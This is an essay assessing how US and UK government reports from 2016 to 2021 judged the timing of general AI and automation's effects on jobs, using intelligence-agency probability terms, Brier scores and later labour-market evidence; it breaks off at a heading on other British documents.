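# Government Reports on General AI: What They Judged and How the Judgments Aged

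## How to score an official forecast of general AI

In October 2016 the White House judged it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. This judgment appears in the cover letter to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The forecast is hard to grade because the 20 years run until October 2036, and as of December 2026 just over half of them have passed.

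The two possible outcomes also can't be confirmed equally early. If a machine of the kind described appears in 2029, grading can start that day, but if none appears, nobody can be certain of the result until the window closes. Ten years without one would support the forecast somewhat, though how much depends on when the authors thought it might appear. Suppose they meant a one-in-eight chance, spread evenly over the 20 years. Ten years without a machine would then lower the chance for the remaining ten to about one in fifteen. If they thought nearly all of the chance lay in the second decade, those ten years would hardly lower it from one in eight.

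The Council uses "narrow AI" to mean AI that addresses a specific application, such as translation, image recognition or driving. General AI, or AGI, is a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks." A timeline judgment is any statement, dated or vague, about when AI will or will not reach some level of capability.

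The definition of general AI is demanding, since a strict reading disqualifies a system for being unable to do one ordinary mental task. It is also vague about whether the person in question is an average adult or an expert, which tasks make up the full range, and who would run the test. The Council gave no procedure for deciding whether the prediction came true, which forecasters call "resolution".

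### Who is making the judgment

Official reports on AI are written by different kinds of groups, and this affects whose foresight is being judged. A subcommittee with members from 20 departments and agencies, plus several White House offices, developed the Council's report. A senior committee reviewed the text and concurred, so what the report says about general AI is the administration's own view.

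The UK's 2017 review came from outside government. Ministers gave the job to Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. Their brief was to report on how AI could best thrive and grow in the UK, according to the government press release *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Hall and Pesenti (2017) made 18 recommendations in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*. Because their brief was about growing an industry, it would be odd to mark them down for not saying when general AI might arrive.

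Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and the commission delivered its final report in 2021. According to the commission's *Preface*, Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who reached consensus on the final text. Consensus makes forecasts harder to score because the commissioners may have disagreed about the odds, but the reader sees only the view they settled on.

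An error in the 2016 report is therefore fairly directly a government's error. An error in either of the other two is mainly the advisers' error, though the government is responsible for whom it appointed, what it asked them, and what it did with their answer.

### Forecasts and goals

Some dated sentences in these reports set goals, though they look like forecasts. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, the chair and vice chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that by 2025 the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community "must be AI-ready." The commission's *AI and Warfare* describes the state it wanted the Defense Department to reach, which includes baseline digital literacy for warfighters and access to digital infrastructure and software.

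One way to tell a goal from a forecast is to ask what the writer would have to admit if the date passed unmet. A forecaster would have to admit being wrong about the world, while someone who set a goal would only have to admit that the work did not get done, and may have expected that from the start. Schmidt and Work described the government as a long way from ready, so the date seems meant more to push the government than to predict what would happen. Whether the Pentagon met it is a fair test of execution, but very little evidence of how well the commission foresaw the progress of AI.

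The same letter does predict that AI will be the most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity, but it gives no date or measure, so nobody can resolve the prediction. The letter also mentions China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, but this is a report of China's goal rather than a forecast.

### Three tests

A timeline judgment can be scored on three separate questions. The simplest is whether the predicted event happened by the stated date. The second is whether the probability attached to the judgment was about right. The third is whether the judgment was reasonable given the evidence its authors had.

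A forecast can give the right probability, or rest on good reasoning, even when the less likely outcome occurs. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10 percent and it rains, the 10 percent may still have been right, provided rain falls on about one in ten of the days that get that forecast. The forecaster may also have read the charts well or badly, whether or not it rained.

The outcome test for the 2016 judgment has to wait until 2036, unless general AI arrives sooner. The reasonableness test can be applied now, because the evidence available in 2016 will not change. The confidence test is harder to apply because calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can only be measured across many forecasts. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter on how intelligence agencies learn, names meteorologists,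 expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers as well-calibrated experts. They all get a great deal of high-quality feedback, which governments do not get on general AI. One forecast with a 20-year window cannot show whether the forecasters are well calibrated, but it can still be scored if someone first converts "very unlikely" into a number.

### Turning words into numbers

Intelligence agencies have struggled with such phrases for decades. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the estimator Sherman Kent looked back on an estimate of whether an attack was coming. He held that the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then choose words that conveyed exactly that judgment. He also distinguished things that are knowable but poorly known from things nobody can know yet because the people who will settle them have not decided. Whether general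 AI would arrive by 2036 seems to have involved a good deal of the second kind of uncertainty, since the answer depended partly on investments and research choices that nobody had made in 2016.

The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976, as a CIA history article recounts. The present rules came later. The National Intelligence University traces them to the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, after which Congress required reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties each phrase to a range:

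| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgment, and an analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under the directive, analysts should also state clearly the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that someone can check the judgment later. By that standard, the 2016 sentence does fairly well on timing, less well on likelihood, and poorly on the nature of the outcome, because the definition leaves so much open.

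The 2016 report did not adopt this scale. The directive applies to intelligence products, not White House science reports, and the report neither cites it nor puts a figure on "very unlikely." The office that issued the directive had a seat on the subcommittee, as did the CIA and the National Security Agency, so some of the people involved probably knew the scale. That is weak evidence about what the phrase meant to whoever drafted the letter. Use of the scale is patchy even inside the agencies. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called it restrictive and cumbersome and thought analysts unlikely to use it. Reading "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent is a convention borrowed from the intelligence agencies. It is sensible because the scale was in force in Washington at the time and nobody designed it with this forecast in mind.

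### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For a single yes-or-no event the common modern form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure below.)

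Take the middle of the "very unlikely" range, 12.5 percent. If no general AI appears by October 2036, the score is 0.125², or about 0.02. If one does appear, it is (0.125 − 1)², or about 0.77. The ends of the range, and a coin flip for comparison, come out like this:

| Stated probability | Score if general AI does not arrive | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.02 | 0.77 |
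| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The choice of number within the range affects the score a good deal if general AI arrives but barely affects it otherwise, which is a reason to show the whole range and not only the midpoint.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the score they should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating a number above or below q makes the expected score worse.

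A single score is still weak evidence of skill. Events with a one-in-eight chance sometimes happen, so a score of 0.77 could reflect either bad luck or bad judgment. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while saying 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, and that gap is the evidence of skill. For general AI, there is no series of repeated occasions to score and no past frequency to use as a baseline. The nearest substitute is to compare officials with other people who forecast the same thing at about the same time, such as the AI researchers who answer expert surveys.

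### Judging 2016 from 2026

The reasonableness test can be applied without waiting, but the person applying it already knows how AI developed after 2016. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) defines hindsight bias as arising when people do not realize how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world. The event then seems more likely than it was beforehand.

In a chapter for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), Richards Heuer described the experiments that bear most directly on reviewing old estimates. In one, researchers gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. People who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who read the same account but were told the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Across six such experiments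 with 547 subjects, being told an outcome roughly doubled its apparent probability.

That is probably the high end. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication record for the founding 1975 study, lists one successful replication and two failures. Hindsight bias is worth guarding against, but it does not make every later criticism of an old forecast worthless.

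A related error is to judge a decision by how it turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a heart operation with an 8 percent death rate and asked them to rate the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. The effect held even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

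Some learning from outcomes is legitimate, though. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, it is correct to think blue somewhat more probable than before. Progress since 2016 is likewise evidence about how hard general AI was all along, but the Council's authors did not have that evidence.

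It is unclear how far people can correct for hindsight bias. Heuer reported that telling subjects about it and urging them to compensate did not help. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reported that participants' average estimate for the true outcome fell from about 59 to 49 percent when the instructions changed from hindsight to foresight. Making people argue for the other outcomes also seems to work. The National Research Council cites a study in which physicians listed reasons for each of several possible diagnoses before estimating what they would have thought in advance.

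Heuer's remedy is for the reviewer to ask whether the opposite outcome would have been predictable from the information available. Suppose AI had stalled after 2016, as it did in the earlier slump known as the "AI winter." If the reviewer concludes that the Council should have foreseen that stall, and also that it should have foreseen the boom, then the evidence of 2016 fitted both, and the Council is not to blame for missing the boom. It may still be to blame for how sure it was, because its own footnotes cite a large review of past technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

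## The 2016 White House report

In May 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, announced a series of public workshops on AI and chartered a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council to follow the technology. The subcommittee produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* about five months later. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the cover letter that contains the 20-year judgment.

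The office and its co-hosts held five workshops between May 24 and July 7, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people came in person. Most sessions dealt with the law, social uses, safety and economics of AI. The office also invited written comments and received 161. In its account of this process, the National Science and Technology Council mentions asking researchers how the government could tell that general AI was getting close, but not asking anyone for a date or a probability. The forecast therefore looks like the officials' own summary of what they had heard and read.

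### Three statements about timing

The report's best-known statement, in its cover letter, is that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years. In the main text, the Council wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades." It attributed this view to a consensus of private-sector experts and added that its own Committee on Technology agreed. A footnote to the quoted sentence gives expert estimates of when general AI would arrive, ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

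These statements do not fit together well. "Decades" means at least two, so the main text rules out general AI before about October 2036, while the cover letter allows a small chance of it. The footnote is harder to reconcile with either the main text's supposed consensus or the cover letter, because at least one expert gave 2030 as the expected arrival date and so presumably thought general AI more likely than not within 14 years. A survey cited later in the report, in which half the respondents saw at least even odds by 2040, is also hard to reconcile with them.

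However, a range shows only the extremes, and a single outlier could account for the 2030 date. The most charitable reading is that the three statements describe different parts of one opinion, in which the officials thought general AI would probably take several decades, saw a small chance of it before 2036, and knew that some experts disagreed. The phrase "at least decades" doesn't fit this reading, because it presents the central estimate as a minimum.

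Obama's remarks in a *Wired* interview at about the same time support the charitable reading. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term risks of AI, includes extracts from the interview. Obama thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off, spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are," and allowed that it might never come. His remarks were not an official forecast, but they suggest that people in the White House were thinking of the middle of the century.

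### What the companion documents add

Alongside the report, the Council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the subcommittee that coordinates federal research on computing and networks. The plan is more informative about general AI than the main report and more careful about who believed what. It says that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away, but that there was "no general consensus." Two subcommittees of the same Council therefore disagreed in the same month about whether experts had reached a consensus.

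The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan likewise reported little progress on general AI, but suggested that the field might be entering a third wave of research. It described a first wave based on rules that programmers wrote by hand and a second based on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. The third would aim at systems that could explain themselves and apply what they had learned to new kinds of task. A short passage on long-term safety considered software that might eventually rewrite itself, and called for research on how to monitor and confine such systems. The plan gave no dates for any of these developments.

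The next change came in December, in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a follow-up on jobs. Its cover letter repeats the October forecast almost word for word but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely." Holdren and Smith signed both letters, ten weeks apart. The table compares the five statements, using the probability ranges that US intelligence agencies assign to "very unlikely" and "unlikely" for the two cover letters.

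| Document | Statement | Implied chance of general AI by October 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| October cover letter | "very unlikely" in 20 years | 5–20% |
| October report, main text | not for "at least decades" | none, if taken literally |
| October report, footnote | expert dates from 2030 to centuries away | above 50% for some experts |
| Research plan | most researchers say decades away | low, but no figure |
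| December cover letter | "unlikely" in 20 years | 20–45% |

The missing "very" affects the score. The middle of the "unlikely" range is 32.5 percent, which would earn a Brier score of about 0.11 if general AI does not arrive by 2036 and 0.46 if it does. The October wording would earn 0.02 and 0.77. The December letter does not explain the change. The forecast may have been softened on purpose, perhaps because the heads of three economic and domestic policy offices were now signing it too, or an editor may have just cut an adverb. An editor's cut seems more likely, since the rest of the sentence hardly changed. If so, this is further evidence that the people who wrote these letters were not choosing their words from a scale of probability terms.

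### The reasons for expecting a long wait

The Council's main technical argument was that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI. It explained in a footnote that it saw narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend the solution to one into general intelligence.

This was a fair description of the best-known systems of 2016. NITRD's examples were Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Se-dol. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of either one to use it for anything else. These systems also learned slowly. A master Go player has played a few thousand games, but AlphaGo trained on so many that a person would need hundreds of years to play them.

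But there was evidence on the other side, some of it in the same documents. Elsewhere in the report, the Council described machine learning as a general approach to solving many different problems, given data about them. The research plan lists when machines first beat people at chess (1997), trivia (2011), Atari games (2013), image and speech recognition (2015), and Go (2016). The plan notes that the dates were getting closer together and that the winning systems increasingly relied on machine learning. One family of methods was taking over tasks that had seemed to need separate ones. A careful reader in 2016 could have seen this as a sign, though not proof, that the chasm was narrowing.

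The footnote's premise no longer holds. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) measures how exposed different jobs are to AI by matching records of what people do with Claude, a general-purpose AI system made by Anthropic, to 321 occupations. Claude may still fall short of general AI, but Anthropic did not need a new method for each kind of work people use it for.

The Council next pointed out that researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by widening narrow systems, and had made little headway. How much this proves depends on the methods they used. For much of that time they wrote rules by hand, and their systems could not learn or handle uncertainty. Computers were also far weaker. The research plan gives a reason not to read too much into such failures. In the 1960s, artificial neural networks could solve only very simple problems, and they became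 useful for hard ones only after hardware improved and researchers adapted the algorithms to it. By 2016, most of the progress the Council reported relied on them.

A long run of failures is still evidence, and a rough calculation shows how much. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and revise the estimate of that chance downward after every failure. On the simplest version of this model, if the chance in the first year was 1 in k, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next m years is

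m / (k − 1 + n + m)

Researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, so n was 60 in 2016, and the forecast makes m 20. Starting with even odds for the first year (k = 2), which is far too hopeful, gives a probability of 20/81, or about 25 percent. Starting at 1 in 100 gives 20/179, or about 11 percent. The model leaves out the growth in money, data and computing power, which should raise these figures. Even so, it suggests that "very unlikely" was a reasonable conclusion from past failure, if perhaps a little low, but it doesn't support "at least decades" as a minimum.

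The Council's last argument was that people in AI had been too optimistic before. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Early forecasts of machine translation were also far too optimistic, and the Council judged that the technology had become usable only in the several years before the report. If the most optimistic forecast in the footnote, 2030, were off by the same factor of four as Simon's, the actual date would be 2072.

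The Council's two examples were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often AI forecasts are too early, though its report also cites a broader review of failed predictions. Experts had also recently underestimated progress. Between 2011 and 2015, the best programs on a well-known image recognition test cut their error rate from 26 percent to 3.5 percent, and the Council noted that the pace of improvement had surprised AI experts. Errors in both directions are a reason to be less sure of any predicted date, including a late one. The Council also used experts' poor record to discount early dates but relied on expert consensus for a late one, and the two positions are hard to reconcile.

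The only source the Council gave for that consensus was the footnote with the wide range of dates. Some of the public comments do support it. In the extracts MIRI published, Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about the prospects of "superintelligent AI." Sven Koenig, writing for a group of AI specialists within the Association for Computing Machinery, thought AI with superhuman, broad intelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, considered general AI unlikely in the near term. By contrast, the company GoodAI described how it was already trying to build general AI.

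However, Smith and Koenig were writing about machines that surpass people, while the Council's forecast was about machines that match them. Someone who believes the first are decades away could still expect the second much sooner. Smith and Koenig also represented scholarly societies, so the Council may have used "private-sector" to mean everyone outside government. MIRI picked its extracts for their bearing on safety and the long term, so they cannot be used to tell how opinion divided among the 161 responses. The comments make it plausible that most experts expected a long wait, but they do not establish a consensus on "at least decades."

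Together, the reasons justify a low probability but not a flat denial. Given the evidence available in 2016, the cover letter was easier to defend than the main text, which was overconfident.

### How people reacted at the time

MIRI welcomed the report, although it existed to warn about the systems that the Council thought were distant. It called the result "very promising", mainly because the Council had acknowledged the debate about the risks of advanced AI and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI reprinted the passage about "at least decades" without disputing it, even though the same passage leads to the conclusion that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

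Bill Hibbard, the author of a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, was much less pleased. The Council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, compared AI instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected AI to put many people out of work in the near term and eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than a person. He wanted the government to be frank about this and give the public a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems.

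Hibbard also suspected that the officials knowingly understated the matter to avoid alarming people. He offered no evidence for this, and the documents suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the officials repeated what most of the researchers they heard from seem to have believed.

Neither Hibbard nor MIRI said that 20 years was too long. Hibbard's complaint was about how much AI would change, and he gave no date for machines that could do every job. Two reactions are a small sample, but both came from people with good reason to attack a complacent forecast, and the fact that neither disputed the date suggests it was well within the range of informed opinion in 2016.

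### A forecast that is already due

The officials also made a forecast that can be checked before 2036. In October the Council reported an analysis by the president's economic advisers suggesting that automation would harm lower-wage jobs most. In December the Executive Office of the President set out the evidence and applied it to "the decade ahead", which ends this month.

The evidence came mainly from two studies. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace over the next decade or two, and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, objected that machines replace tasks and that most jobs combine many tasks. They put the share of jobs at risk of disappearing completely at 9 percent. The two groups disagreed about the size of the effect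 but agreed on who would feel it. The economic advisers sorted the Frey and Osborne results by hourly pay, while the OECD researchers sorted theirs by education:

| Group of jobs or workers | Share at high risk of automation |
|---|---|
| Jobs paying under $20 an hour | 83% |
| Jobs paying $20 to $40 an hour | 31% |
| Jobs paying over $40 an hour | 4% |
| Workers without a high school degree | 44% |
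| Workers with a bachelor's degree | 1% |

The first three figures are ambiguous because the advisers titled their chart as a share of jobs but labeled its axis "Median Probability of Automation". The chart could mean that 83 percent of low-paid jobs were at high risk, or that the typical low-paid job had an 83 percent chance of being automatable. Either way, low-paid jobs were far more exposed than higher-paid ones, but the advisers did not predict that 83 percent of low-paid jobs would disappear.

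The jobs forecast assumed that some abilities would remain hard to automate. The Executive Office of the President argued that AI still could not replicate creativity, human judgment, or social and general intelligence, and that well-paid jobs depend more on these abilities. It also expected work that needs manual skill to stay in demand, but much of that work is badly paid, which weakens the link between high pay and difficulty of automation. The same assumption helps explain why general AI seemed so distant, so an error in the jobs forecast would also count somewhat against the longer-term forecast.

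The report did consider that it might be wrong. A box titled "The End of Work?" described the argument that AI might take over routine mental work, and that people's remaining advantages would erode as the technology improved. It cited language processing, translation, basic writing and music composition as areas where this was already visible. The report called the most extreme version of the scenario speculative and kept it apart from the near-term forecast. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a web summary published with the report, was more cautious. It said that specific predictions were not possible, but then named drivers and cashiers as likely to lose their jobs or see them change.

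Ten years later, the weakness in US employment is mostly in white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the findings of a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2 percent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall reflects reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

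Other work from the same institute is consistent with this. Its chief economist, Levanon (2026), said in March in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* that AI was starting to eliminate office jobs while employers were short of blue-collar workers. Unemployment was high among young college graduates but not overall. This is nearly the opposite of what the OECD figures implied in 2016.

The 2016 forecast was about pay, though, and white-collar jobs are not always well paid. Clerks and receptionists, for example, often earn little. Testing the forecast properly would mean sorting today's job losses into the wage bands that the advisers used, but the Burning Glass figures sort them by type of work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that more than 70 percent of employment in declining occupations could be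 in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. Office and administrative support is one of the main groups, along with retail and transportation. The study covers the next decade, so it cannot confirm the 2016 forecast, but it shows that a slump in office work could still fall mostly on people with low wages.

The best evidence in the officials' favor concerns pay. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations where people use AI heavily with occupations where they use it little, before and after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the heavy-use occupations relative to the others. The fall was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 percent for service workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. The comparison is valid only if the two groups of occupations would otherwise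 have followed parallel trends, which is a strong assumption for the years after the pandemic. If the result holds up, the officials were right about who would be hurt, though the harm came through wages rather than employment.

It is also unclear how much of the office slump AI caused. Irwin and Brown report the researchers' own caution, from Burning Glass and RAISE US, that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that growth would have continued at its old pace. RAISE US has a stake in the subject too. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), about two dozen companies and philanthropies back the nonprofit to help workers adapt to AI.

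The timing is another reason for doubt. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the first job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced this kind of AI to the general public, around the same time. Very few employers could have reorganized around it that quickly, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

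The most direct evidence of a possible AI effect is in hiring for junior roles. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. Even this is not conclusive, because those industries may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic. The strength of manual work also does not prove that automation spared it. Levanon lists immigration policy as a major influence on the labor market, and a smaller supply of workers could produce the same shortage.

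The forecast looks wrong on employment so far, because the missing jobs are in offices and the rest of the economy has grown. It may turn out to be right on wages. It has no Brier score because it was made without a probability. It was a reasonable reading of the research available in 2016, but that research rested on experts' guesses about which skills machines would learn last. The Executive Office of the President was too sure of the forecast when it wrote that research "consistently finds" the threatened jobs among the lower-paid.

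## The 2017 Hall–Pesenti review in the UK

A year after the White House published its 20-year judgment, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti gave British ministers a review meant to help expand the country's AI industry. The UK government had announced the review in March 2017 as part of its Digital Strategy, and it was published on October 15. Ministers meant to use it in business and culture policy, and in discussions about a possible "sector deal" between the government and the AI industry.

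The 18 recommendations cover skills, data, research and the use of AI by employers. Hall and Pesenti proposed an industry-funded master's program, and conversion courses to bring a broader range of people into the field. They also called for more data from publicly funded research to be made available and for the Alan Turing Institute, a data science research body, to become the national institute for AI. Pesenti said they had concentrated on recommendations that were "both practicable and deliverable."

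None of this depends on when general AI might arrive, a question that the review's scope made unlikely to come up. Hall and Pesenti excluded ethics and the future of work, the two subjects most likely to raise the question of how capable machines will become. They also defined AI as a set of general purpose digital technologies. "General purpose" here means having uses across the whole economy, as the steam engine did, and is unrelated to general AI. For a technology of that kind, the obvious questions are how fast firms will adopt it and what hinders them.

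Hall and Pesenti knew that others were asking about general AI, because they had considered the 2016 White House report. But they make no forecast about general AI in the opening third of their review, where they define AI and make the economic case for it.

Hall came closer to discussing general AI less than four weeks after the review, writing in *Time is right to capitalise on artificial intelligence* (Hall, 2017) that it was "still an open question" whether machines would ever really outperform the human brain. The remark doesn't address when this might happen, and outperforming people is a higher bar than matching them, so it is consistent with almost any probability for 2036. It does suggest that Hall, at least, was not holding back a confident forecast.

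### The £630 billion

The review's predictions about AI come from consulting firms. The most prominent is Accenture's estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035. Because it gives a number and a date, it looks much easier to score than a forecast that calls something "very unlikely."

The review's forecast of what AI could add to the UK economy by 2035 is hard to test. One reason is that it compares the real economy of 2035 with an imaginary one that had less AI in it, which nobody will ever be able to measure. Britain may be unexpectedly rich in 2035 for reasons other than AI, or a recession or war could hide a real gain from it.

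The wording also leaves unclear whether the £630 billion is for 2035 alone or for the whole period. British output in 2017 was about £2 trillion. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, AI would have to raise average growth to about 3.1 percent for 18 years to make output £630 billion higher in 2035. If the £630 billion is instead a total for the whole period, it averages £35 billion a year, which is less than 2 percent of 2017 output. Growth since 2017 has been well below 3.1 percent, but this does not refute the estimate even on the first reading, because most of the gain could come late.

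The forecast also can't be given a Brier score, because the word "could" doesn't specify a probability.

In its press release, the UK government wrote that the proposals would help to "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy," without giving a date or mentioning Accenture. This made the figure harder to test, because someone who read only the press release could not tell when the money was expected.

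### Robot doctors and driverless taxis

Hall and Pesenti took their other forecasts from PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017), a report meant to help businesses decide where to invest in AI. PwC's specialists worked with companies and Fraunhofer, a German research organization, to describe nearly 300 possible uses. They rated each use on factors such as the time it would save consumers and whether the necessary data existed, considered whether the technology was feasible, and then estimated how soon the use would catch on. The forecasts are therefore about adoption, which depends on customers and regulators as well as on what machines can do.

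PwC sorted the uses in each sector into "ready to go," "medium-term" and "longer-term," and Hall and Pesenti reprinted some of these lists without any years. The web version of PwC's *Sizing the prize* gives years for similar categories: near-term (up to three years), medium-term (three to seven) and long-term (seven or more). It is fairly safe to infer that the same ranges apply to the reprinted lists.

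| Sector | Ready to go (by about 2020) | Medium-term (about 2020 to 2024) | Longer-term (2024 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Medical insurance, smarter scheduling | Data-driven diagnostics, virtual drug development | Robot doctors that diagnose and treat |
| Automotive | Driver assistance, such as lane centering | On-demand parts manufacturing and maintenance | Engine monitoring and predictive maintenance |
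| Transport and logistics | Automated picking in warehouses | Traffic control | Autonomous trucking and delivery |
| Technology and entertainment | Content recommendation | Telemarketing that can hold a real conversation | AI-created content for individuals |

The entries in the first column required little foresight, since drivers could already buy cars with lane centering in 2017. Those in the second are hard to prove wrong, because PwC wrote of "medium-term potential," which a few hospitals using AI in diagnosis would satisfy.

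Robot doctors are the most interesting entry because a machine that could do everything a doctor does would be a long way toward general AI. PwC predicted that they would catch on in 2024 or later but gave no end date, so the forecast could have failed only if they had caught on sooner, which they did not.

AI has barely begun to diagnose and treat patients since the review. In October 2026 a pilot started in Utah that lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The pilot covers a tiny part of medicine. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI already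 renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications in the state.

PwC deserves more credit for describing how it would happen. Its specialists expected doctors to use AI as an aid at first, then hand over whole tasks once they had enough experience to trust it. Utah has written almost exactly that sequence into its rules. The specialists also expected patients, doctors and regulators to slow the change, and the small scale of the pilot nine years later is consistent with that.

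PwC named autonomous fleets for ride sharing as the automotive use with the highest potential, but left them out of all three timing lists. The UK government's press release also mentioned "on-demand self-driving cars" without saying when they would be available. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026). In the same month, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. PwC was right that the technology would work and that regulators would remain an obstacle, but the timing of its forecast can't be judged because it gave no date.

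The clearest miss is in a PwC list that Hall and Pesenti did not copy. PwC expected AI-created content for individuals in 2024 or later, but anyone could get a text written to order from ChatGPT in late 2022. PwC may have meant personalized films and music, which would make the miss smaller. But it also said machines could not replicate creativity, leadership and emotional intelligence, much as the White House did in its 2016 report on jobs.

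Accenture and PwC both sell advice on adopting AI, so they had a commercial reason to make the benefits look large and near. It is therefore a little surprising that PwC's clearest error was to place something too far in the future. The evidence from Utah and Waymo is American. Using it is fair to PwC, whose lists were not about any one country, but it is little help in judging whether the lists were a good guide for Britain.

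### What other British documents judged

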